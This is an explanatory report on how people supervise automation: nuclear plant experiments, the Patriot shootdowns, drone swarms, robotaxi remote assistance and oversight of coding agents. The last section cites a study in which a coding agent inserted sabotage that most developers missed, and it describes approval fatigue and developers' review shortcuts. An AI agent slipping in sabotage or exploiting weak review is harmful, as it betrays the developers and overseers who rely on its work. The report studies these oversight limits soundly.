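Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 2019 experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. A valve had failed, but the system that helped with the procedures had kept working, and more help from a working system might well make a broken valve easier to deal with. The experiment had also not measured routine performance, so nobody could compare performance with and without a failure, which is the comparison the effect is about.

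Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators also reported more difficulty staying involved as the automation increased, which fitted the prediction. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real decline in performance.

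Jamieson and Skraaning answered the last objection by adding data from two more scenarios. This gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, but they still found none. They thought the operators' opinions might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system. They also noted that the meta-analysis had itself used indirect signs of poor awareness, such as following wrong advice.

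The extra data weaken the objection about the number of crews, but they cannot show how crews respond to wrong automation, because the automation was never wrong in this experiment. The result is still useful to designers because it suggests that trained crews can use highly automated procedures and remain able to deal with a fault in the plant.

### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute about the valve widened in 2024. When the valve stuck, the procedure system could not go on to its next step, so the crew lost the system's help even though the software had no fault. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experimenters had defined failure too narrowly, and they proposed classifying failures by how they come about.

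In an elementary failure, a function stops working, for example because it has lost power. In a systemic failure, the automation does what its designers intended, but with false data or in conditions they did not plan for. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, flight control software acted on bad sensor readings. Skraaning and Jamieson also included breakdowns between people and automation, such as when a machine switches to another mode without making the change clear.

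Systemic failures are especially dangerous for an operator with many agents. The operator can see that a submersible needs help if it loses power and stops, but a submersible with a faulty depth sensor may keep searching and reporting success, giving the operator no sign that it needs attention. Few experiments have studied such failures. When Kanaan and Donmez applied the classification to 93 failures in driving research, they found only two studies that had used a systemic failure.

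Fifteen commentaries responded to the proposal. In hers, Endsley attacked the 2019 experiment again, partly because nobody had validated its measure of awareness. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that no measure of awareness had been validated well enough for process control. Shayne Loft, of the University of Western Australia, agreed that the ratings had probably not captured what the crews knew at the time. But he also criticised laboratory experiments, including his own, for making automation fail at random. Experienced operators learn when a machine tends to fail and watch it more closely at those times, which participants in such experiments cannot do.

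Laboratory results may therefore overstate how much experts lose, but they may also understate it, because most experiments include several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure and are better at detecting later ones, while an operator of very reliable equipment may see only one failure in years.

In an experiment published in 2025, researchers at the University of Western Australia dealt with this problem by making the automation fail only once. The 192 participants monitored simulated air traffic for aircraft on course to come too close. One aid highlighted these conflicts and near misses but left the participant to resolve them. The other resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and some had both.

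| Aids provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Resolution | (Basis of comparison) |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the more powerful aid missed a conflict, a reliable highlight helped people notice the miss 23.6 seconds sooner than people without one. But when the highlighting failed, far more people missed the conflict, even though they had the lower degree of automation and still chose every action themselves. The researchers think participants had relied on the highlights to know where to look.

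This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that it is safe to automate analysing information but not choosing actions. Choosing an action keeps people thinking about the problems they know of, but it cannot help them with a problem the display has left out.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and fires at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it, which is called management by exception.

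John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot since the 1970s, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Crews' first instructions were not to use the automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

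The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Tornado was lost. As the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were broad enough to include a descending aircraft. The Tornado should have identified itself as friendly when queried electronically, but its equipment had a fault the airmen did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a limited view of what else was in the air.

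Accounts differ on how much time Patriot operators had. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* says they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and that their displays were confusing and often incorrect. The Ministry of Defence says the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. Both could be true if the ten seconds were the veto period in automatic mode and the minute was the total time available. But the ministry's account is specific to this shootdown and draws on witness statements, so the Tornado is a doubtful example of a veto that came too late.

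More time would not have helped the crew, because they saw no reason to use it. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After this loss, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they could look again before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The launched missile flew towards the false track, and its own seeker found the F-18. Hawley believes the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode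 or forgot what the order would do. The precaution made the system harder to understand, because the same order could now mean "prepare" or "fire", depending on the mode.

An Army general asked afterwards how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks they cannot, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an updated version of that paper, groups the problems of supervisory control into loss of situation awareness and decay of skills.

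*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the computer's error to an earlier cause, a gap between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. The Tornado inquiry gives some support to each explanation, since it lists both the classification criteria and the training among the contributing factors. Better criteria might have prevented the false alarm, and a crew with more practice in questioning the system might have caught it.

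After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots, forbade any Patriot launch without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This took the decision away from the machine, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Hawley and colleagues saw no alternative to automation in air defence, because modern threats approach too fast for people to manage without it.

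### What helps

Telling operators to pay closer attention helps little if nobody can stay attentive to an uneventful display for more than half an hour. Bainbridge wanted alarms for every rare event that somebody must notice quickly, and if necessary alarms to monitor the alarms. Failures of the automation should also be obvious. A controller that compensates for a small leak keeps the readings normal until the leak grows too large, and the operator then discovers a serious fault with no warning. To prevent this, the system can report when it is making unusually large corrections to hold a reading steady.

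No alarm sounds when the automation does not detect its own mistake. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays meant to help drivers foresee trouble when an automated driving system fails silently. The displays were associated with higher situation awareness, which was associated with more successful and earlier takeovers, but the analysis found no significant direct effect of the displays on takeovers. This fits the idea that a display helps by letting people find the problem themselves. However, the researchers measured awareness with a rating scale, and the Macquarie study suggests that drivers judge their own awareness poorly.

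Transparent displays, which explain the automation, are a more general remedy. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear plant simulators. In two of them, the displays showed what simple automatic devices, such as controllers and safety interlocks, were doing, and the crews performed better. The third found no such benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own display, much like an agent reporting on its work.

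The difference may come from how much a person has to take in. A symbol beside a valve can show at a glance that a controller is holding it shut. Following an agent's series of decisions as it works through a procedure takes time and attention that the operator also needs for the plant. The Army aviators who understood their situation less well when given the automation's explanations may have had the same difficulty. An operator directing a dozen agents would have to read such explanations from all of them.

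An independent second aid can make failures easier to notice, as the highlighting did in the air traffic experiment. It has to be reliable and should not depend on the same sensors as the first. If one faulty depth sensor feeds both the submersible's steering and its warning system, the two are likely to fail together, and the operator may take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

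Designers can also follow Onnasch and colleagues and leave the choice of action to the operator. Making those choices takes time, so the operator can direct fewer agents. This approach makes most sense for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as firing a missile.

Practice is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, where that is impossible, train on a simulator. Operators at one plant practised on their own initiative, switching the process to manual on night shifts when no manager was present. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should include general strategies for solving problems as well as drills. Bainbridge pointed out that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when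 the instructions don't cover a situation.

After 2003, the Army began to teach Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications, and it added cases like the two shootdowns to their training. According to Hawley, however, it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. In *The ironies of human factors*, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker extend Bainbridge's argument to human factors' own standard remedies, including training and procedures, which they call ironic when they make the problem worse. A short course that leaves crews more confident but no better at spotting errors would be an example.

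Directing more agents can give an operator some practice at handling failures. If one agent fails every 600 working hours, its operator deals with a failure about once every 15 weeks. An operator with 12 such agents deals with one every 50 hours, or roughly once a week, and has more chance to stay skilled at handling common faults. But the same operator would still see a fault that occurs once every 60,000 hours per agent only about once every two and a half years, and could practice handling it regularly only in a simulator.

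## One operator and many vehicles in practice

In recent simulations, trials and commercial services, the number of vehicles per person has ranged from three to well over a hundred. The people in these cases had very different jobs, so a higher number does not always mean better automation.

| Case | Vehicles per person | What the person did | What the machines did | Who dealt with trouble | Setting |
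|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisk and NASA, 2026 | 3 aircraft | Supervised flights and talked to air traffic controllers | Flew set routes | Supervisor, with the controllers | Simulation |
| Building inspection, 2026 | 5, 10 or 15 drones | Launched and rerouted drones, and flew one by hand if necessary | Flew, inspected and returned to charge | Pilot | Simulation |
| CODE, 2018 | Up to 6 real and 24 virtual aircraft | Set objectives | Divided the work, searched and attacked mock targets | Largely the aircraft | Field trial |
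| OFFSET, first team, 2021 | About 80 to 90 real robots on the main days, plus virtual ones | Started prepared plans and ordered tactics | Chose routes and went home when necessary | Commander, safety spotters and a battery crew | Field trial |
| OFFSET, second team, 2021 | 174 robots | Turned a commander's plan into tactics | Divided and carried out the tactics | A health engineer and a field crew | Field trial |
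| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 cars for each person on duty | Answered questions from cars | Drove | A special response team | Routine service |

### Aircraft and small drone fleets

The lowest number of vehicles per operator comes from the setting with the strictest procedures. Wisk Aero, an American company, is developing a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, reports that in July 2026 Wisk completed a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor on the ground oversaw three such aircraft. The aircraft flew set routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area under instrument flight rules, so air traffic controllers directed them. The controllers used their existing procedures while also handling conventional traffic.

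Those procedures probably limit how many aircraft one person can supervise, even if the aircraft fly perfectly, because a controller expects a prompt answer to each call and a supervisor can hold only one conversation at a time. The researchers measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload, both in routine flight and when things went wrong. The announcement gave no results, so the researchers have tried three aircraft per supervisor but have not yet shown that number to be safe.

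Xu and colleagues took more detailed measurements in their simulated building inspection, in which six pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time. They paused the simulation at intervals, hid the display and asked the pilots questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | Workload rating (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected by the fleet |
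|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

The scores suggest a lower limit than the researchers' five to ten for operators who need to know how each drone is doing, because almost all of the loss in awareness of individual drones came between five drones and ten. Awareness of the mission's overall progress barely fell, from 0.76 to 0.71 and then 0.70. With ten drones, the pilots still had a fair idea of which buildings were nearly finished but were much worse at saying which drones were in trouble.

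The drop in work per drone with the largest fleet is harder to interpret because some drones may have had little left to do. The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, and 15 drones covered about 90 per cent of them. Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic for actual flights, and one would fly 15 only in a simulator.

In war, a shortage of people can determine how many vehicles one operator directs. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies bomber drones, assigns all five drones in a raid to one pilot to save manpower. Ukraine is building more autonomy into its drones and ground robots for the same reason. The figure of five therefore reflects the unit's needs, and may or may not be the number at which a pilot performs best. A commander with one pilot and five drones might accept a higher rate of lost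 drones than an inspection company would, which would widen the acceptable span of control.

Through its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme, the US military wants software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles from many manufacturers across land, sea and air. The programme opened a competition for companies in January 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the military will publish the results when the competition ends. The November announcement promised a lower workload but did not specify how many vehicles one operator would direct. A mixed fleet could well be harder to supervise than a uniform one of the same size, because the operator has to remember what each type can do and how it fails.

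### What US rules allow

Section 107.35 of the US federal aviation regulations prohibits a person from piloting more than one small drone at a time. It covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), so it does not apply to an aircraft like Wisk's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the rule for an applicant who shows that the flights will be safe. Drone light shows depend on such waivers. One pilot may launch hundreds of drones, but each follows a path the designers programmed in advance, and the organisers keep the public out of the area below. If a drone malfunctions, the pilot can land it or stop the show, but has few other decisions to make.

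A separate rule, section 107.31, requires somebody to keep the drone in sight. A company that wants one person to watch several inspection drones from an office therefore needs relief from both rules. It has to show that the drones can avoid other aircraft without a person watching the sky, and that one person can manage several drones at once.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, that would allow routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight without individual waivers. The rules were written for highly automated aircraft and would replace the traditional pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all of a company's flights, and flight coordinators would monitor the flights and step in when necessary. Companies need waivers until a final rule takes effect.

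The proposal also limited how many drones a company could have in the air under the simpler of two kinds of approval. For parcel delivery, the limit was 100. These limits applied to the company as a whole. With 100 drones in the air, ten coordinators would each look after ten drones, while two would each look after 50.

Manufacturers also want fewer people per drone. Lawrence (2026) reports in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* that Adam Bry, head of the American drone maker Skydio, thinks more reliable and autonomous aircraft could let police forces expand their drone programmes without an operator for every drone. Skydio would sell more drones if this happened, so the claim needs support from measurements of how often police drones require help.

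### Swarms of a hundred robots

The largest numbers come from trials funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky military research. Its CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) programme developed software for aircraft that must keep working when an enemy jams their radio links and satellite navigation. In tests in Arizona in 2018, a human mission commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. The aircraft's software then coordinated how they would find and attack targets behind simulated air defences.

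When the aircraft lost contact, they continued the mission according to the commander's earlier instructions. This makes the number 30 hard to compare with the others, because a commander without a radio link can neither monitor the aircraft nor intervene, and would have no more work with 300 aircraft than with 30. The tests showed that many aircraft could act on one person's objectives, which is only part of supervising them.

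Another DARPA programme, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), held its final exercise in November 2021 in a mock town at the Army's Fort Campbell. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one of the two teams commanded its swarm and how hard the commander had to work.

The robots were small, cheap drones and ground vehicles. They had to search the town for printed tags that stood for clues, civilians, enemies and bombs. Some tags had radio beacons that could "neutralize" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a simulated medic revived it.

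The commander sat in a room with no view of the town and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the buildings and robots in miniature. The team had prepared a plan for each mission, and the commander started each phase with a virtual button. The commander could then order further tactics, such as surveying a particular building. Software picked nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own routes. Drones flew home by themselves after finishing a task.

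Adams and colleagues estimated workload from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. A program turned these measurements into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

| Period | Estimates | In overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 measured shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 432 | 70 | 16% |
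| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 | 5% |
| 17 November, midday shift | 1,250 | 76 | 6% |

On 16 November, official visitors were watching, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. The commander launched a large group within seconds of the start, and 74 different robots went out in the first 35 minutes. Many got in each other's way. Commanders usually waited for the robots to resolve this themselves, but this one began issuing orders early to get the swarm moving. Some of the overload therefore came from helping robots that might not have needed help, as in the maze experiment, where people kept correcting their two robots.

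The longest spell of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came after the visitors had moved on. The commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many had been neutralized and how many drones needed new batteries. Commanding whole groups at once did not help with these counts.

On 17 November, the commander had trouble with strong wind and a failing communications network. The commander's workload score reached the overload range around the time of a test flight of just two drones, when the display failed to show the order and the commander had to fix the problem. The number of robots alone therefore predicts workload poorly.

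The figure of 3 per cent could be too high or too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from an average in a model of a different task. One of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the work. The noise meter also failed for much of the time. On the other hand, stress speeds up the heart and breathing, and the program sometimes reported heavy physical work when the commander was not active enough to explain it. Because of rain, four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual robots.

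Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week, so a soldier with ordinary training might do worse. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and the trial shows that an expert can command about a hundred robots while staying below overload most of the time. But the study measured workload and did not compare how well missions went with 25, 50 and 100 robots, so it does not show whether the last 50 were worth having.

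The commander also had a lot of help. Safety spotters stood in the field, and a crew changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Somebody had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived neutralized drones. The researcher studying the commander relayed radio messages.

The other OFFSET team had one person control 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots in the same exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes the people who worked with that operator. A commander made the plan and adjusted it but did not touch the controls. A "swarm health engineer" watched the network and diagnosed faulty robots, and a field operations officer led the crew that launched, collected and repaired them. The team developed these roles over several exercises as it learned how much responsibility one person could handle without becoming overloaded.

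The ratio of 174 robots to one operator is accurate, but an army using the swarm would also have to supply the rest of the team. If the whole team numbered 12, there would be 14 or 15 robots per person. An earlier project reported its number more plainly, as 50 drones under a team of two. The second OFFSET team expects better hardware to reduce the need for field support. Longer battery life would do so directly, but an engineer would still have to work out why a robot has stopped responding.

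### Cars that ask for help

Swarm commanders decide when to give an order, whereas a driverless car usually makes contact first, and someone from a shared pool of people answers. Driverless car companies call this remote assistance, and most stress that it is not remote driving.

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in February 2026, the American company Motional described how its cars get remote help. If parked vehicles block a car's lane at a busy pick-up point, for example, the car stops and sends a remote agent a request with a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it determines that the manoeuvre is safe. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where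 it is and Motional may send someone to it.

This resembles management by consent, except that the car can also reject an instruction that conflicts with what its sensors detect. This gives some protection against a hasty answer from the operator.

A vehicle must also be able to act safely when no operator responds. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck without a response would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Level 4 vehicles can share a pool of operators because they can stop safely without help, and a slow answer usually causes a delay and may block traffic.

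Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the companies' answers by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. While driving, a remote worker can attend to only one car.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gave the clearest staffing figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) states that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The cars drove more than four million miles a week and gave over 400,000 rides. The agents answer requests and do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars.

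The 70 Waymo remote assistance workers are based at two centres in the United States and two in the Philippines. They include a US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents. Only this team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

### Why 43 cars per person is not a span of control

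Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 agents gives about 43 cars per agent. Each agent helps one car at a time instead of supervising 43, and may never deal with most of the others. The ratio depends on how often agents get requests, how long each request takes to answer, how long a car may wait, and who takes over the hard cases.

The most important missing figure is the request rate. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff step in. Aurora wrote that the frequency varies. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, called its figures confidential and said they could be misleading because its technology was improving quickly.

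A rough calculation shows how much this leaves open. Waymo's four million miles a week come to about 24,000 miles an hour, averaged over day and night. Suppose an answer takes one minute, and agents should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the rule of thumb from missile and drone experiments. Each agent can then answer 42 requests an hour, and all 70 can answer 2,940. The number of miles per request at which the pool would reach its limit is

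24,000 / 2,940 ≈ 8

The published ratio of cars to staff is therefore consistent with very different levels of autonomy. It would be enough if cars requested help every eight miles, or if they requested it every 800 miles and the company kept spare staff for busy periods.

The website Human Progress argues that the cars cannot merely be remote-controlled, because there are only 70 agents for 3,000 cars. That is right, since one person cannot drive 43 cars at once. Human Progress also infers that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. This is plausible, but the ratio shows only that the cars do not need help most of the time. A car that needed one minute of help in every 30 would be independent for 97 per cent of the time but would still need an agent twice an hour.

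Motional came closest to reporting a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. If other interactions had stayed as frequent as in 2022, the total would have fallen by almost nine-tenths. But Motional published no totals, so the share could also have fallen because other interactions became more common.

The companies were more forthcoming about delay. The senator had asked how long it takes from a car's request until a person begins to respond. Waymo gave a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and the other averages lay between 80 and 300 milliseconds. Most of these figures must be signal travel times rather than response times, because nobody can understand an unfamiliar junction in a quarter of a second. The span of control depends on how long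 a car waits for a free agent and how long the agent then takes to understand the scene.

The 70 agents also do not include the staff who drive out to stranded cars. A company could therefore improve its ratio by using fewer remote agents and sending more people to the roadside, even if its cars needed just as much help.

Regulators can set a ratio too. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote safety operator for every three driverless cars, and has since loosened the rule. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it requires the same staffing for cars that request help every five minutes as for cars that request it once a day. If regulators instead limited how long cars could wait for help, a company whose cars requested it more often would have to employ more operators.

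### Why a shared pool helps, and when it fails

A pool of agents can serve more cars than the same people working separately. Suppose each car runs for an hour between requests and then needs one minute of attention, with both times varying at random as in the earlier queueing example. If each agent is assigned 42 cars, a car waits nearly two minutes on average for help. If ten agents share 420 cars, the average wait falls to about four seconds, although each agent is just as busy. The wait is shorter because a car in the pool waits only when all ten agents are occupied, rather than whenever one particular agent is occupied.

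However, the agent who answers may never have seen the car before. Agents in a pool have to understand every scene from the beginning, while an operator with a few drones can remember what each was doing. The car can help by sending a good description and a proposed plan.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to his office. A car can best reject bad advice when it can detect the danger itself, such as a person in its path. When it requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, it may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

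The pool's quick responses also depend on cars detecting when they need help. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

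A car that misidentifies a closed road as open detects no problem that would trigger a request for help. Waymo's agents wait for requests, so neither more agents nor a faster connection would catch this kind of error. The company has to learn of the problem in another way, perhaps from the police, a passenger or a program that compares the car's route with official road closures. It can then close the road to the whole fleet with a single order. Until then, each car that arrives may make the same mistake, because they all run similar software.

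Such failures also make a low request rate ambiguous. A fleet may send few requests for help because it drives well or because it fails to detect its own errors. To tell which, a regulator would need to compare the requests with incidents in which a car should have requested help but did not.

Requests can back up when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

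The calculation for the shared pool assumed that cars run into trouble independently. Suppose instead that a power cut makes 100 of the 420 cars ask at the same moment. Ten agents can answer ten requests a minute, but about seven ordinary requests also arrive every minute, which leaves room for only three of the extra ones. Clearing the backlog then takes about half an hour:

100 / (10 − 7) ≈ 33 minutes

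The same staff who kept the average wait to four seconds would leave some cars standing at junctions for many minutes, unless they handled the most urgent requests first. A company can keep extra people on call, but they need time to start work, and if its fleet covers several cities, it may have to train them for each one.

A company can also reduce how often its cars request help. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests in the next power cut. But fewer cars will request confirmation from a person before crossing, so more will depend on whether the car has interpreted the junction correctly.

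## One person and many software agents

A software agent can usually stop in the middle of a task without harming anyone, whereas a driverless car that waits too long for help can block a junction. One person should therefore find it easier to supervise several agents than several cars. But somebody normally has to judge the work an agent delivers, which may take longer than assigning the task.

Researchers know most about coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The user uses ordinary language to describe a change to a program. The agent then reads the program, edits its files, runs commands and tests, and reports what it did.

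### From instruction to review

Suppose a developer wants to let a web shop's customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. The developer tells an agent which columns to include, which parts of the program it may change and which tests the result must pass. The agent works alone for 20 minutes, then stops to ask whether to include cancelled orders. The developer answers, and the agent finishes. The developer reads the changes, tries the download and finds the dates in the wrong format. The agent corrects them, and the developer checks again.

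Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, compared this kind of work with Sheridan's five functions. They watched 19 experienced developers spend about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, using their usual agents, and then asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervised the agents.

| Sheridan's function | What developers did with coding agents |
|---|---|
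| Planning | Wrote down the goal, the limits and the test of success |
| Instructing | Usually handed over the written plan as it was, and gave separate instructions mainly to correct finished work |
| Monitoring | Watched the agent, or left it alone and did something else, then reviewed the finished work |
| Intervening | Told the agent what to correct, or corrected it themselves |
| Learning | Sometimes wrote the lesson into a file that the agent reads before later tasks |

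The biggest change is in monitoring. The developers treated waiting and reviewing as separate stages, and did much of their checking only after the agent had finished. While an agent worked, one participant planned the next task for another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Park and colleagues had explained Sheridan's functions before the participants drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided up their work.

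Park and colleagues also studied 102 long discussions among developers on Reddit. In the 30 they read first, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. People may write most about what annoys them, so these counts are a poor measure of working time, but they are consistent with the diagrams.

Many of the developers on Reddit put more effort into planning to save effort later. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could edit, the behaviour expected and what the agent must not touch. These correspond to the goals, requirements and prohibitions in Miller's delegation. Others did not trust written rules, because an agent may give them less weight as a session grows longer. They used hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points. One hook ran the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent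 could fix a mistake before building on it.

### How closely developers watch

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years' programming experience and used agents daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set the agent's permissions and standing instructions, drafted plans with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result.

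The developers rarely watched the agent for long, probably because they had divided the work into small tasks that it finished quickly. When they noticed a mistake halfway through, they could not always correct the agent. One developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again, losing the work done so far, whereas a drone operator who changes a route keeps the distance already flown.

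The interviewees talked most about review. They found an agent's code harder to read than their own, and there was a lot of it. They also felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts. If a review takes ten minutes and the agent needs two rounds of corrections, the developer spends half an hour reading, even if each correction takes one sentence to request.

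To save time, the developers used four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan. They accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the changes and the agent's explanations for anything odd. They also trusted agents on unfamiliar subjects, where errors are hardest to spot, which is a form of automation bias. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

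Tests are the easiest of these shortcuts to justify, provided that somebody has checked the tests. If the agent in the web shop wrongly assumes that customers never want to see cancelled orders, it may leave those orders out of both the spreadsheet and the test, so the test would not reveal the mistake.

Interviews cannot measure how many errors the developers missed, and the developers were describing small tasks and the agents of mid-2025. Other evidence suggests that people miss a lot. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Of those who saw an explicit warning, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code.

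### Approving every action

An operator can try to catch mistakes earlier by approving each action before the agent takes it, which is called management by consent. This was the default setting in Claude Code when Anthropic studied millions of interactions between people and agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

New users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it for around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

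Anthropic concluded that experienced users had stopped approving every step and instead watched for moments when they were needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the rise in automatic approval may have come from people changing a default they disliked. The study also did not measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

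Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. An operator with several agents depends on the agents' questions because nobody can watch them all at once. However, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude might ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

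Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is hardly enough time to look at another agent. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Newer figures suggest that approving each action gives little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, but people who answer dozens a day may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

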